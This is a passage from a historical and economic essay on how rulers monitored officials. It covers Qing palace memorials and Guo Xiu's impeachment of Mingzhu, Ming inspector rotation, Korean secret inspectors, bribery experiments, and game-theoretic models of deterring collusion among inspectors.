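With these numbers, the ruler does best to intervene after half of all accusations and about 5.2% of favourable reports. The threat must then be about 4.3, and the official would lose 87 by carrying it out. He would also lose 10 from the intervention itself. He would face this combined loss of 97 about one time in twenty, for an average loss of 5. If he lets the informant speak, he has an even chance of losing 10, which also averages 5. Either way, the average loss cancels what he gains from corruption.

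Ignoring half of the accusations helps the ruler protect informants. An informant's safety depends on the ratio of σ₁, the chance of an intervention after an accusation, to σ₀, the chance of one without an accusation. A high ratio makes an intervention strong evidence that he talked. By acting on fewer accusations, the ruler can keep the ratio low while intervening against fewer officials whom nobody has accused.

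Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer suggestive evidence from Britain. Until 2004, the body that reviewed company accounts investigated only when it received a credible complaint, so a firm under investigation could guess that its auditor had reported it. The body then began to examine a number of firms every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this an anecdote and accept that the rise may have other explanations.

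Under this policy, an unprompted investigation can hurt an honest official, and if it hurts him enough, he has less reason to stay honest. The uncertainty that protects truthful informants also protects malicious ones. The ruler cannot judge his success by counting complaints under one fixed policy, because any number of complaints, even zero, is compatible with any amount of corruption.

A Qing emperor could create some of this uncertainty without drawing lots. He could have several correspondents in one region, order inquiries for reasons of his own, and wait months before acting on a letter. A governor in trouble would then struggle to work out who had written about him, which gave the writer a protection that a censor who impeached someone in open audience lacked.

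### Guo Xiu reads the signals

Guo Xiu was a censor of this kind, and the emperor helped to make him one. As a county magistrate in the lower Yangzi region, Guo had been blunt, and once knocked a military commander's agent into a canal for demanding a bribe. Guy's book *Three Impeachments* recounts how the Ministry of Personnel refused to endorse him for promotion because his county owed back taxes, and how the emperor overruled it. Guo then finished outside the top twenty in the qualifying examination, and got his place only because a grand secretary suggested dropping two of the men above him.

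The most powerful man at court was Mingzhu, a Manchu aristocrat and grand secretary who wrote up the emperor's spoken orders as edicts. During a drought in the summer of 1687, the emperor asked his officials what was wrong with the government, and most assured him that nothing was. Dong Han, a minor official at the observatory, replied that the court should listen to more people, and Mingzhu answered that the emperor already listened to his ministers. That autumn the emperor announced that censors could impeach people on hearsay, pointing out that anyone who had taken a bribe was unlikely to admit it. Mingzhu objected that wild accusations had brought disaster on the late Ming, but the emperor replied only "Noted."

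Guy argues that this was more a signal than a change in the law. Censors could already use hearsay, and they could still be impeached if their charges proved false. In 1679, just after the fall of Mingzhu's predecessor, the same emperor had condemned accusations based on hearsay, probably because he wanted to stop the attacks on the fallen man's followers. Now he wanted accusations and rewarded them. A few weeks after the announcement, the censor Chen Zizhi accused a provincial governor of extortion, and the emperor praised Chen and ordered his promotion at the first opportunity.

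In February 1688 Guo impeached Jin Fu, who directed the Yellow River works, for spending millions to no effect and seizing farmland. The emperor, who already disliked the land scheme, asked Guo in front of the court whether his memorial mentioned any courtiers who interfered in river business. Guo said it did not. About ten days later he submitted another memorial, which accused Mingzhu of altering imperial orders, selling provincial posts and taking a share of the river funds. The following year he accused three scholars from the emperor's private study of selling their influence, including the calligrapher Gao Shiqi and Wang Hongxu, who later wrote secret memorials.

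The courtier Li Guangdi claimed in his memoirs that the emperor himself had drafted the charges against Mingzhu and had Gao pass them to Guo. *Three Impeachments* doubts this, since an emperor certain of Mingzhu's guilt could simply have dismissed him. The emperor had probably heard the allegations before, though. According to one anecdote, an official told him in private that Mingzhu was corrupt, and when he asked Gao why nobody had reported it, Gao replied, "Who wants to die?"

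Guy thinks Guo's charges were probably accurate, but the emperor had also shown that he would welcome them. A censor who knew of an equally corrupt minister still in favour had good reason to wait, and the emperor might have taken his silence as good news. When a ruler is the last check, the people who report to him study his moods, so he receives more evidence for what he already suspects than for what he has never considered.

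All the men Guo accused lost their posts, but most soon returned to office. Jin Fu was back in charge of the river in 1689. The third scholar, Chen Yuanlong, returned in 1691, and Mingzhu, Gao and Wang Hongxu all held office again in 1694. The only exception was Jin's private secretary, Chen Huang, who had no degree to protect him from imprisonment and died in prison.

Guo did worse than most of them. The emperor promoted him within months to joint head of the Censorate, but his enemies knew whom to punish. In 1689 Foron, Mingzhu's protégé and one of the emperor's private correspondents, reported that Guo came from a family that had resisted the Manchu conquest. This was partly true, because a kinsman had raised a militia and attacked the county capital. The emperor encouraged Guo to retire, and he did not get another post until 1700.

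Guy explains the light penalties by what the emperor needed. The emperor worried that nobody else understood the river as well as Jin did, and he valued the scholars' help in winning over educated Chinese. He had also relied for years on Mingzhu's advice about appointments, and after dismissing Mingzhu he issued an edict saying that those appointments had been his own choices. A harsher judgment on Mingzhu would have called the emperor's own judgment into question. These cases don't show how impeachments usually ended, since Qing censors rarely attacked anyone so powerful. They do suggest that a ruler can receive accurate charges against his favourites through a direct channel and still be unwilling to part with them.

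### Gatekeepers, children and guilty emperors

Guo charged that censors had to show their memorials to Mingzhu before submitting them. He also alleged that Mingzhu and an ally took bribes when they assigned censors to cases, and Foron had once been a head of the Censorate. *Three Impeachments* finds these claims plausible, though nobody can now verify them. If they are true, censors kept their legal right to address the emperor, but the man they had most reason to accuse read their memorials first. Palace memorials were valuable in large part because they bypassed the ministers who handled ordinary paperwork.

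When the emperor was a child, reports addressed to him went to whoever ruled on his behalf. Regents governed for the first eight years of the Kangxi emperor's reign, and any complaint about one of them would have gone to the regents themselves, who distrusted censors from the start. Adult emperors could also be hard to reach. In the summer of 1687 the court left Beijing to escape the heat, the ministries forwarded only urgent business, and Dong Han's proposal lay untouched for months. The following winter the emperor's grandmother died, and mourning kept him from conducting business until late February. Couriers could take palace memorials to an emperor on his travels, as Isangga's did, but this did not ensure that he would take an interest in them. The historian Ray Huang portrayed the Ming emperor Wanli, who reigned from 1573 to 1620, as so isolated by eunuchs and flatterers that he may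 have stopped trying to find out what was happening.

Reporting straight to the ruler provided no remedy when the ruler himself was the wrongdoer. Censors had a duty to criticise policy as well as to impeach officials, but their criticism went to the ruler, who had made the policy and could dismiss them for criticising it. Even an attack on a minister required tact. Guo began his memorial against Mingzhu by recalling that the sage king Shun had dismissed corrupt officials who had served his predecessor. This precedent let the emperor change his mind about Mingzhu without admitting a mistake.

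Secrecy made this problem worse. When Guo impeached Jin Fu in open audience, everyone present could see how the emperor responded. The historian Beatrice Bartlett, whom Elliott cites, pointed out that palace memorials let the emperor decide matters without setting precedents that might bind him later. They also let him do nothing about a report. If a governor wrote that the emperor's own taxes were causing a famine, the emperor could write "Acknowledged" in red and send the letter back. After 1722 the governor had to return even that letter to the palace at the end of the year.

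## Short commissions and rotation

An inspector who could write privately to the emperor could still take a bribe to keep quiet. The Ming court tried to make such bribes less worthwhile by giving each regional inspector about a year in a province, then sending someone else to inspect the same magistrates.

A magistrate who bribes an inspector is paying for protection, and an inspector on a short commission cannot protect him for long. The next inspector may discover both the offence and his predecessor's silence. Suppose a report would cost the magistrate 100 ounces of silver, and later exposure by a successor would cost him and the first inspector 100 each. If the chance of exposure is one in four, silence saves the magistrate 75 ounces on average, so he will pay up to 75 for it. The inspector expects to lose 25 and will accept anything above that, so they can agree on a bribe. If the chance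 is 60%, the magistrate will offer at most 40 and the inspector will want at least 60, so they cannot agree.

Short commissions also make it harder for a corrupt magistrate and inspector to trust each other. When they deal with each other year after year, the magistrate can stop bribing an inspector who betrays him, and the inspector can report a magistrate who stops paying. Both threats weaken as the inspector's departure approaches.

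A successor may have his own reasons to report misconduct. Herbert Kaufman, cited in Zeng's *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* (2017), found that rangers in the American forest service could hide bad practice from their superiors but not from their successors, who had a strong motive to report it before they became complicit. But this works only if the successor looks for misconduct and reports it. If every new inspector expects a bribe, the chance of exposure falls to nothing, and rotation only increases the number of inspectors the magistrate has to bribe.

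### A regional inspector's year

The Censorate proposed a censor for each tour and the emperor made the choice, as Chen Guoping (2022) explains in *明代监察系统内部监察制度析论*, a study of internal supervision in the Ming censorial system. The chosen censor held the seventh of nine ranks, while the heads of the Censorate held the second. He could not tour his home province, where relatives and old friends would have expected favors from him. Ordinary officials faced a similar ban. Zeng notes that imperial China usually moved them after three years, so the inspector's one-year commission was shorter than the usual term of the officials he inspected.

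Before leaving Beijing, the inspector needed a warrant. Academia Sinica's *Detailed Warrant* describes the document, which stated the reason for his mission and bore the seal of the Office of Scrutiny for Justice, one of six small offices that checked the ministries' paperwork and served the emperor directly. The inspector received the warrant at the Meridian Gate, the main entrance to the palace. When he reached his post, officials checked its registration number to detect counterfeits. One surviving warrant, from November 1652, sent Xiang Mi to Jiangxi in the early Qing, which had kept the Ming procedure.

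The warrant also set a deadline. When the inspector finished, he returned the original to the Office of Scrutiny for Justice, which sent it to the palace for cancellation so that he could not go on using the emperor's authority.

On tour, the inspector read through the files of local offices, heard lawsuits, reviewed sentences and counted what was in the granaries. Rules of 1532 reserved some tasks for him, including reviewing death sentences and checking claims to military merit. By then most provinces also had a governor, who dealt with taxes, walls and troops. The inspector was to examine the results and correct abuses, but sensibly he was not allowed to add regulations of his own, since he would leave before anyone knew whether they worked.

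An inspector was replaced at about the end of the year, and the Censorate then assessed him. The rules for this assessment grew stricter. In 1449 the court told the heads of the Censorate to report whether each returning inspector was competent. From 1470 inspectors had to list the cases they had taken over and say which they had finished. From 1471 the heads of the Censorate had to either vouch for an inspector before he could resume his ordinary duties or ask the emperor to dismiss him. In 1497 the court added dismissal as a penalty for overrunning the commission. In 1530 the censor-in-chief Wang Hong drew up twelve articles that required inspectors to travel diligently, hear cases in person, refuse flattery and avoid luxury. The Censorate was to check each returning inspector against them one by one.

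A standard form followed in 1534. The inspector had to list the officials he had recommended, impeached, admonished or dismissed, as well as the virtuous widows he had honoured, the students he had examined and the dikes he had repaired. This let the Censorate compare inspectors. But each inspector filled in the form himself. Most of its entries recorded how much he had done, and it had no entry for bribes he had taken.

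### Low rank and the hope of promotion

The Han inspectors of 106 BCE were the early model for using junior officials to check senior ones. Official salaries were graded in piculs, a measure of grain. De Crespigny's *An Outline of the Local Administration of the Later Han Empire* puts an inspector's grade at 600 piculs and that of the administrators he inspected at 2,000. The inspector could report to the throne but could not act on his own initiative, and the administrators could dispute his authority and often defied it.

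A junior inspector had little to lose by offending a powerful man, and he could gain a great deal if the court approved of his report. Zhu Bo, a minister of the late first century BCE, explained this incentive when he objected to paying inspectors more. By custom, he said, an inspector could expect a 2,000-picul post after nine years, or earlier if he did unusually well, so low rank and a generous reward made inspectors eager. He argued that inspectors of average ability would just protect their positions if they already held a high grade.

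This is close to the economists' advice that an official's future reward should exceed what he can steal. But a man with a small salary has little fear of dismissal, and a rich landowner can offer him more than the salary is worth. The inspector's honesty therefore depended on his believing that promotion was both likely and valuable. Nine years is also a long time to spend in one circuit. In Zhu's account, ambition kept inspectors honest, whereas the Ming later relied on rotation.

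The court could not decide whether it wanted an inspector or a stronger provincial government. In 8 BCE it renamed the inspectors governors and raised their salary grade to 2,000 piculs. It reversed the change in 5 BCE and restored the governors in 1 BCE, and Emperor Guangwu brought back inspectors in 42 CE. Over time the inspectors also gained the power to combine the forces of several commanderies, the districts that the administrators ran, to put down local disorder.

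The inspectors drew their authority from the central government, so they weakened with it in the late second century. In 188 the minister Liu Yan recommended replacing them with governors of ministerial standing, and the court appointed three, including Liu. Such governors could suppress small rebellions that had defeated a single commandery, but de Crespigny notes that their provinces often became organised rivals of the court. Uematsu (2008), in *後漢時代における刺史の「行政官化」再考*, observes that warlords built their power on commanderies when the first half of the dynasty collapsed, but two centuries later they built it on provinces, which the court had originally created for inspection.

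### Korea's secret inspectors

The kings of Joseon Korea (1392–1910) appointed secret royal inspectors, or amhaeng-eosa, for one journey at a time. The king gave a junior official sealed orders to open only after leaving the capital. The orders named districts that the court had drawn by lot from more than 300. The inspector travelled in disguise and asked ordinary people about their magistrate. He then revealed himself, produced a metal tablet that entitled him to post horses, and examined the accounts and storehouses. If he found that the magistrate was stealing, he could seal the storehouse.

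On his return he gave the king two reports. One covered the conduct of the magistrates in the districts on his list and along his route. The other described the hardships of the people and suggested ways to relieve them.

The lots and the sealed orders dealt with a weakness of the Ming tour. A Chinese magistrate knew that an inspector would come every year, and could put his registers in order and brief his witnesses. His Korean counterpart did not know when anyone would come, and the inspector learned his destination too late to sell the information. However, Korean inspectors were not followed by successors on a regular schedule. If a secret inspector took a bribe, years might pass before another drew the same district, and by then the grain and the witnesses could both be gone.

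### Bribery between strangers

Nobody can test how the Ming dynasty would have fared with permanent inspectors, but Klaus Abbink, an economist then at the University of Bonn, tested part of the logic of rotation in a laboratory. He did so after the German government had ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999) describes the experiment in full, and a journal published the paper in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

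Students played 30 rounds of a game in pairs, one as a firm and the other as a public official. The instructions never mentioned bribery. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, an invented currency, and paid a fee of 2 for making an offer. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount. She then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the other 16 people in the session. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose everything they had earned in the game and have to stop playing.

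When the firm paid a bribe of 6 and the official returned the favour, both players ended the round with 48 talers. If she kept the money and decided honestly, she had 54 and the firm had 28. A selfish official who would not deal with that firm again should therefore keep the money and decide honestly, and a firm that foresees this should offer nothing. In a lasting relationship she has more reason to return the favour, because the firm may pay her again.

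Abbink compared 18 pairs from the original version of the game, who had stayed together throughout, with 54 new players whom a computer matched with random partners in every round. Rotation cut the average bribe offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. With rotation, firms made no offer in two thirds of the rounds, and officials granted fewer of the favours that firms did try to buy. Some corruption persisted even among strangers who could not identify each other.

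Later experiments agree more about how rotation affects officials than about how it affects the people who bribe them. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries more often took the money without returning the favour when they faced strangers. German firms responded by offering bribes less often and in smaller amounts, but the effect on Chinese firms was not statistically significant. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, Špalek and colleagues (2020) tested a version in which officials had committed themselves to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer corrupt decisions.

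These results support the claim that a bribe buys less from someone who will soon be gone, but they are weaker evidence about inspectors. Abbink's official makes a decision that the firm wants, whereas an inspector sells silence about something that has already happened. The game has no successor who might discover what an inspector concealed, and the chance of detection was the same with and without rotation, so the experiment doesn't test half of the argument for short commissions. It also changed partners after every decision, while a Ming inspector stayed for about a year, which gave a magistrate time to find out what he liked. The players' anonymity is another important difference, since people in a real province could know an inspector's reputation before he arrived.

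### When successors expose their predecessors

Modern China provides evidence about the missing half, because its Communist Party moves senior officials between provinces partly to control corruption. Zeng studied 31 provinces from 1998 to 2013. He counted members of a province's party standing committee, its top decision-making body, as outsiders if, when they joined, they had spent more of their careers outside the province than in it. The share of outsiders averaged 37% and ranged from 0% to 87.5%. Zeng compared this share with the number of senior officials per 10,000 public employees whom the party disciplined or prosecutors investigated.

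The share of outsiders in a province had no statistically significant effect on either count of punished officials, and the estimates were slightly negative. They should have been positive if newcomers exposed what local networks were hiding. Signals from Beijing, which Zeng measured partly by the length of the communiqué that the party's central discipline body issues each January, did have an effect. The party disciplined about 0.39 more senior officials per 10,000 employees in a year with the longest communiqué than in a year with an average one, compared with a mean of 4.5.

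Rotation may still be useful. Zeng counted punishments, and if outsiders deterred corruption, there might have been less to punish. His outsiders also governed their provinces, while an inspector's whole task is to find fault. Beijing did not assign them at random, either. *Campaign-Style Personnel Management* finds that in 287 Chinese cities between 2013 and 2020, provincial leaders tended to appoint outsiders where courts had recently dealt with the previous leader's corruption. If provincial appointments follow a similar pattern, a simple comparison mixes the effect of outsiders with the reasons for sending them.

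Who the successor is seems to matter more than whether he is new. In *Weapons of the Powerful*, Zhu and Zhang (2016) studied successions of provincial party secretaries in China between 1996 and 2012. When the outgoing and incoming secretaries had strong rival patrons in Beijing, prosecutors investigated 13 to 17 additional senior officials a year, 15–20% above the average. In other successions, the new secretary more often lacked the power to attack his predecessor's network or tolerated it to win its support.

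Successors do uncover their predecessors' misconduct, but selectively. Zhu and Zhang argue that a new leader goes after his predecessor's followers, who might otherwise obstruct him. A rival may well find real crimes, but he will overlook equally serious ones among his own allies, and he has a reason to accuse innocent people. Ming ministers faced this difficulty with Jing Yangqiao's attack on Xiong Tingbi. If two successive inspectors belonged to the same faction, the second had a motive not to investigate the first.

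### What a newcomer does not know

In 1441 Cao Tai, the regional inspector of Shandong, complained to the emperor about official pay. Local officials received between one and three piculs of grain a month, much of it in paper money, and had to support their families on this for nine years. Cao argued that those who could not manage fell into crime. Inspectors could not remove this cause of corruption. The scholar Gu Yanwu preserved Cao's memorial in the *Rizhilu*, his seventeenth-century notes on history and government, and recorded that the Ministry of Revenue refused to change the rules. The nine-year term also put inspectors at a disadvantage. An official could have most of a decade to learn a district's people, land and records, while an inspector had one year to divide among many districts.

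The inspector relied on local clerks to find the right register and explain it, and on local officials for food, lodging, transport and much of his information. The articles of 1530 warned him against flattery and extravagance, and from 1534 the provincial surveillance office had to report every quarter on the size of his escort and the banquets he received. Hu Shining, a head of the Censorate in the same period, described prefects who stayed on their knees in an inspector's presence. More senior men called on him every day until they had no time for their own work. Anyone who contradicted him risked a damaging line in the next assessment, so officials were unlikely to tell him that he had misunderstood their province.

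*A Study on the Evaluation and Appraisal System of Ming Dynasty Civil Officials* (Yu, 2016) finds that the three-yearly review of local officials came to rely mainly on written assessments. The court in Beijing had several levels of government check the assessments, but failed to ensure that they were true. Officials who obeyed the rules sometimes lost their posts while those who ignored them benefited.

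Inspectors on short tours also had reason to seek results that would show within the year. Chen Guoping describes rules against inspectors who recommended officials too new to have achieved anything, or who padded their impeachments with retired officials. The rules also made it an offence to recommend people and impeach nobody, so an inspector who had found no wrongdoing still needed someone to impeach. A retired official was a safe choice because he had no post from which to retaliate. By 1538 the emperor was complaining about recommendations that listed dozens of people at a time.

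Inspectors could also arrest local bullies, corrupt clerks and people who stirred up lawsuits. Gu approved of this in principle and compared it to how a Han administrator, Yin Wenggui, made an example of a few offenders in each county to frighten the rest. But in bad times, Gu wrote, inspectors used such round-ups to entrap people. The government then stopped the inquiries altogether, which he likened to giving up food for fear of choking. A round-up filled the prison before the inspector's commission ended, while a careful audit of the land tax might take longer, and his successor would get the credit.

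### The temptation to keep a good inspector

Governments kept turning temporary inspectors into permanent administrators, because a capable man who knew a province was useful there. The Han did this with their inspectors, and the Ming did something similar with their governors. The Ming governors began as senior officials whom the court sent from the capital for particular tasks. From the 1430s the posts became regular, and within a few decades most regions had one. The court then relied on regional inspectors, who still served short commissions, to keep the governors in check.

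The Qing suspended and revived the post of regional inspector more than once, and the regents who ruled for the young Kangxi emperor abolished it in 1661. Sixty years later the Yongzheng emperor tried touring censors again. Chen Chen (2017), in *Inspecting Censor and the Politics of the Yongzheng Reign*, explains that few rules defined their work, which left them free to attack old abuses in local government. They soon helped carry out the emperor's reforms as well. But their duties, actual power and formal rank no longer matched. They became a surplus layer of administration, and the court abolished them too.

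Tighter rules, such as those in the Ming warrant, could hold an inspector to his one-year term, but somebody had to apply them. The heads of the Censorate proposed the men for each tour and judged them when they returned. Rotation had made each inspector harder to bribe, but they all still answered to the same few superiors. In the edict of 1538, the emperor blamed the Ministry of Personnel for seeing nothing wrong with the inflated recommendations, and the Censorate for not examining the faults of the inspectors who wrote them. He ordered the Office of Scrutiny for Personnel to expose bad recommendations and threatened to punish its officials if they failed.

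## Inspectorates that watched one another

A ruler who distrusted the men in charge of his inspectors could put the same question to several people who did not answer to one another. The *Arthashastra* applies this idea extensively. In a chapter translated by Shamasastry (1956) in *Kautilya Arthashastra*, the king sends wandering spies to watch his own ministers, priests, generals and heir. Attendants who carry the royal umbrella or stand by the throne observe these men in public, while cooks, barbers and bath attendants observe them in private. Go-betweens take the information to "institutes of espionage", whose officers send out their own spies to check it.

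The wandering spies and the institutes must not know each other. When three sources give exactly the same version, the king is to believe it. If they frequently differ, he is to punish the spies concerned in secret or dismiss them. A minister who wants to buy silence therefore has to find and pay several people whose identities he doesn't know, and the spies cannot agree on a story in advance. The king presumably punishes in secret because a public punishment would show the other spies who their colleague was.

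The *Tirukkural*, a classical Tamil collection of couplets on conduct and government, contains nearly the same advice. In the Himalayan Academy translation, a ruler should have a second spy check what the first reports, keep informants from knowing one another, and accept their findings only when three reports agree. He should never honour a spy openly. Neither book records a king who followed its advice or a case in which three spies caught a minister.

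### The Ming agencies that could accuse each other

There are much better records of mutual surveillance in Ming China, where the agencies knew who was watching them. Xiahou Xuan, a third-century critic quoted by Chen Guoping, wrote that China's first imperial dynasty, the Qin, set supervisors over its officials for fear that they would neglect their duties, then set investigators over the supervisors for fear that they would be lenient. Peter the Great later did much the same in Russia, adding one inspectorate to another. The Ming founder preferred to make existing agencies watch each other. He told his officials in 1395 that he had divided the government among offices of balanced strength, so that none dared to dominate the rest and the throne controlled them all.

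The six offices of scrutiny and the Censorate had no common superior below the emperor. The offices' supervising secretaries held only the seventh rank or just below it, but they could send back faulty memorials from the Censorate, check whether the Censorate had met its deadlines, and impeach any of its staff. In 1516 the head of the Office of Scrutiny for Justice accused Guo Xun, the military commander in Guangdong and Guangxi, and said that the Censorate had left the office's objections out of its report on Guo to shield him. The emperor agreed that the omission deserved an inquiry but pardoned it.

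In return, censors audited the offices' files and could impeach supervising secretaries. In 1411 a deputy head of the Censorate reported that one of his own censors and a supervising secretary had conspired to tamper with a memorial, even though they belonged to rival agencies. The Yongle emperor was angry because he had relied on the offices to prevent this kind of deceit. He ordered a trial, and death for anyone found guilty.

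The surveillance was also far from equal. Chen uses tables of Ming impeachments compiled by the historian Zhang Zhi'an. Of 287 cases that supervising secretaries brought, 102 involved officials of the Censorate or its provincial branches. Of 357 cases that censors brought, only five involved supervising secretaries. Some imbalance was to be expected because the supervising secretaries' offices were small, but Chen also points out that the secretaries served inside the palace and had the emperor's backing.

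In 1573 the chief grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, who led the government for a boy emperor, used the offices of scrutiny to build an explicit chain of monitors. Each ministry, and the Censorate, had to set a deadline for every order it sent out, allowing for distance and urgency. It kept one register and sent copies to an office of scrutiny and to Zhang's Grand Secretariat. If a governor or regional inspector was late, the ministry would report him. If the ministry or the Censorate hid the delay, the office of scrutiny would report them, and if the office hid it, the grand secretaries would report the office. Chen considers this the most valuable of the checks the offices carried out, and credits it with changing how officials worked. But nobody in the chain was assigned to report on Zhang, and the court abandoned the system after he died.

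### Censors against their own chiefs

Investigating censors belonged to the Censorate, but they signed as members of one of its thirteen circuits and did not take orders from its heads when making impeachments. In 1457 the emperor told the heads that they would be held responsible for censors who failed in their duties, and that censors were to impeach any head who failed in his.

In 1374 Ru Taisu, one of the founder's vice-ministers, had already pointed out a gap in this arrangement. Surveillance officials inspected everyone's files, including one another's, but nobody had a fixed duty to inspect those of the central surveillance office. He proposed giving that duty to the office's own censors, and the founder agreed. The job later fell to the censors of the Henan circuit. In 1428 one of them, Zhang Xunli, accused the head of the Censorate, Liu Guan, of greed and abuse of power. The emperor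 consulted his ministers, who supported the charge, and then sent men to bring Liu in.

Censors' accusations against their superiors succeeded less often than their superiors' accusations against them. In Zhang Zhi'an's tables, senior officials of the Censorate impeached censors 12 times, and the court punished the censor every time. Censors impeached officials of the Censorate 19 times, including 13 cases against its heads, and the court directly punished the accused in nine of the 19. Chen infers that the emperor trusted the heads more. The heads may also have had better evidence, or censors may have made wilder charges. Whatever the reason, a censor who accused his chief had a roughly even chance of still working for him afterwards.

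### How the provincial balance failed

Every province also had a surveillance commission, a permanent office that investigated crimes and judged officials' conduct. The founder's regulations of 1371 told commissioners and censors to impeach each other for wrongdoing and to give specific evidence, and threatened punishment for malicious charges. Chen notes that the court annals record such accusations from both sides in the early Ming. By the sixteenth century, commissioners had almost stopped making them. The regional inspector now wrote the assessments on which a commissioner's career depended. Hu Shining, who complained about prefects kneeling before inspectors, added that the most senior men in a province were delivering their official letters to the inspector in person, like couriers.

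In 1527 and again in 1548, the court reminded commissioners of their duty to accuse inspectors. In 1548 it also forbade censors and supervising secretaries to take revenge. Chen finds hardly any cases of commissioners accusing inspectors afterwards. The commissioners reported each quarter on the inspector's escort and banquets, but he could end their careers with a few words.

Governors were better placed to resist the regional inspectors. They held the second or third rank, and governors and inspectors could impeach each other. In 1432 Zhao Xin, the governor of Jiangxi, asked for a ruling because the inspector and the surveillance commission did not report back to him when they finished a case. The Ministry of Rites wanted to make them report, but the emperor refused. Gu Zuo, the head of the Censorate, warned that governors could use such reports to intimidate inspectors into changing their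 verdicts. In 1519 the court also banned governors and inspectors from recommending each other for promotion, since officials who did so were unlikely to impeach each other.

The 1532 rules dividing the duties of governor and inspector also covered famine and war. In a famine, the governor distributed relief, and the inspector could not take part but could impeach him if the relief failed. The inspector could no longer join the governor in announcing a victory, which removed the kind of conflict of interest that Mao Fengshao had faced in Yunnan a year earlier.

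These rules were difficult to enforce. In the 1570s Liu Tai, the inspector in Liaodong, wrongly reported a victory, and Zhang Juzheng cited precedent to discipline him. Liu responded by accusing Zhang of ruling like a dictator. The emperor imprisoned Liu and ordered a hundred strokes and distant exile. Zhang made a show of pleading for Liu, whose punishment was reduced to losing his post, but Zhang later had him banished. In 1587 another senior censor, Zhan Yangbi, reported that governors and inspectors were now going along with each other and handling the same business. Local officials had to apply to both, received contradictory replies, and stopped work.

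Chen traces the system's failure to its purpose of protecting the emperor's power. The emperor decided the outcome of every impeachment, so the agencies supplied him with accusations but could not replace him as the last check. While the court was in reasonable order, the agencies restrained one another. As it declined, overlapping checks turned into duplicated and excessive surveillance, factions used impeachment to attack their rivals, and officials who were supposed to follow the rules followed the emperor's wishes. The court had also upset the balance on purpose, by backing inspectors against governors who might have become too strong. Chen still gives the system some credit for the dynasty's survival for nearly three centuries. That claim is hard to test, because much the same rules were in force in the dynasty's good and bad reigns.

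The Song dynasty (960–1279) experimented with cross-checking before the Ming. Zhang quotes a Song rule that allowed circuit intendants, who supervised groups of prefectures, to report one another for taking cash in place of the food and drink that their hosts owed them on tour. The rule suggests that the court knew about this practice, but it does not show that any intendant reported a colleague. In the preface to *政绩考察与信息渠道*, a collection on how the Song court gathered information about its officials, Deng Xiaonan describes a general policy of comparing reports from several offices and trusting no single one.

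The central ministries received more than 123,500 documents in two months in the early 1080s, about 2,000 a day. Clerks had to sort them before any decision-maker saw them. When the court suspected false reports, it issued more detailed rules and forms, so local offices sent in material that was complete and consistent but partly untrue. The staff who compiled it checked for gaps and discrepancies more than for accuracy.

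### Why a second inspector spoils a bribe

The Ming court paid for several sets of inspectors but gave none of them a clear incentive to expose a colleague. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) worked out the rewards needed in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*. They avoid the regress by having two supervisors watch each other.

In a version with a magistrate, suppose he has hidden taxes worth 100 ounces of silver, and the ruler sends two inspectors at the same time. Each discovers the fraud and can prove it. The magistrate will spend at most 100 on bribes, so he can offer each inspector 50. If one inspector reports the fraud and the other hides it, the ruler pays the honest one 60 and gives the other a penalty as bad as losing 60. If their reports agree, he does neither. The table lists the first inspector's gain, then the second's.

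| | Second inspector reports | Second inspector hides the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| **First inspector reports** | 0, 0 | 60, −10 |
| **First inspector hides the fraud** | −10, 60 | 50, 50 |

If the second inspector is honest, the first gets 0 if he reports the fraud and loses 10 if he hides it. If the second has taken the bribe, the first gets 60 if he reports and 50 if he hides it. Either way, he does better to report, and so does his colleague, although they would both be richer if neither reported. The magistrate could offer one of them more than 50, but then he would have less than 50 left for the other.

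Using two inspectors is cheaper than outbidding the magistrate for the loyalty of one, which would take a reward of 100. With two, the reward and the penalty only have to exceed 50, and the ruler never pays the reward, because both men report. His extra cost is a second salary. He also needs no third inspector, so the chain of inspectors ends without anyone of special virtue at the top, provided the ruler keeps his promises.

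Sending two inspectors everywhere may be too expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the ruler could send the second only some of the time, after the first had reported that all was well. In their model, a heavier penalty does not make up for the lower chance of detection. Suppose the ruler sends a second inspector half the time, offers a reward of 90, and tells neither man whether he is first or second. If everyone expects inspectors to take bribes, an inspector who is sent has a one-in-three chance of being second, in which case he could collect the 90 by exposing the first. He will therefore accept any bribe above 30, and the magistrate can afford about 67 for each inspector he meets. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because inspectors who all take bribes never expose one another.

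Telling every inspector his position doesn't help either. The second inspector would want a bribe of at least 90, but the first, knowing that the magistrate will bribe the second, would accept almost nothing. The magistrate could pay both and still have some of his 100 left.

The ruler can break up the bargain by only sometimes telling the second inspector that he is second, and by not letting the magistrate know whether he has. An inspector who knows he is second also knows that the first has taken a bribe, so he is sure of the 90 if he reports it. The magistrate can't tell whether the inspector knows this, and has already spent money on the first one, so he won't offer enough to keep him quiet. The first inspector now risks being reported, so the penalty begins to matter. If the ruler informs half of the second inspectors and sets the penalty at 220, an uninformed inspector will want at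 least 62 to stay quiet, and the magistrate can afford at most 60.

Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that their model requires inspectors to be unable to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same people meet repeatedly. A Ming governor and a regional inspector worked in the same province for about a year, which gave them plenty of time to agree to collude. The model also assumes that an inspector cannot invent evidence against an innocent magistrate, so it covers silence and collusion but not false accusation.

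The *Arthashastra*'s rule is weaker in one respect. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the ruler can tell which inspector lied because the honest one has proof. When spies' stories often differ, the Indian king punishes or dismisses them, and the honest spy may be among them. A spy who thinks the other two have taken bribes would be wise to tell the same lie. He is not supposed to know who they are, but he may well guess what they will report, especially if everyone at court knows what the king already thinks of the minister.

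### When three inspectors are worth little more than one

Having several inspectors helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three inspectors misses a certain kind of fraud 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that one inspector's failure doesn't change the chance of another's, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

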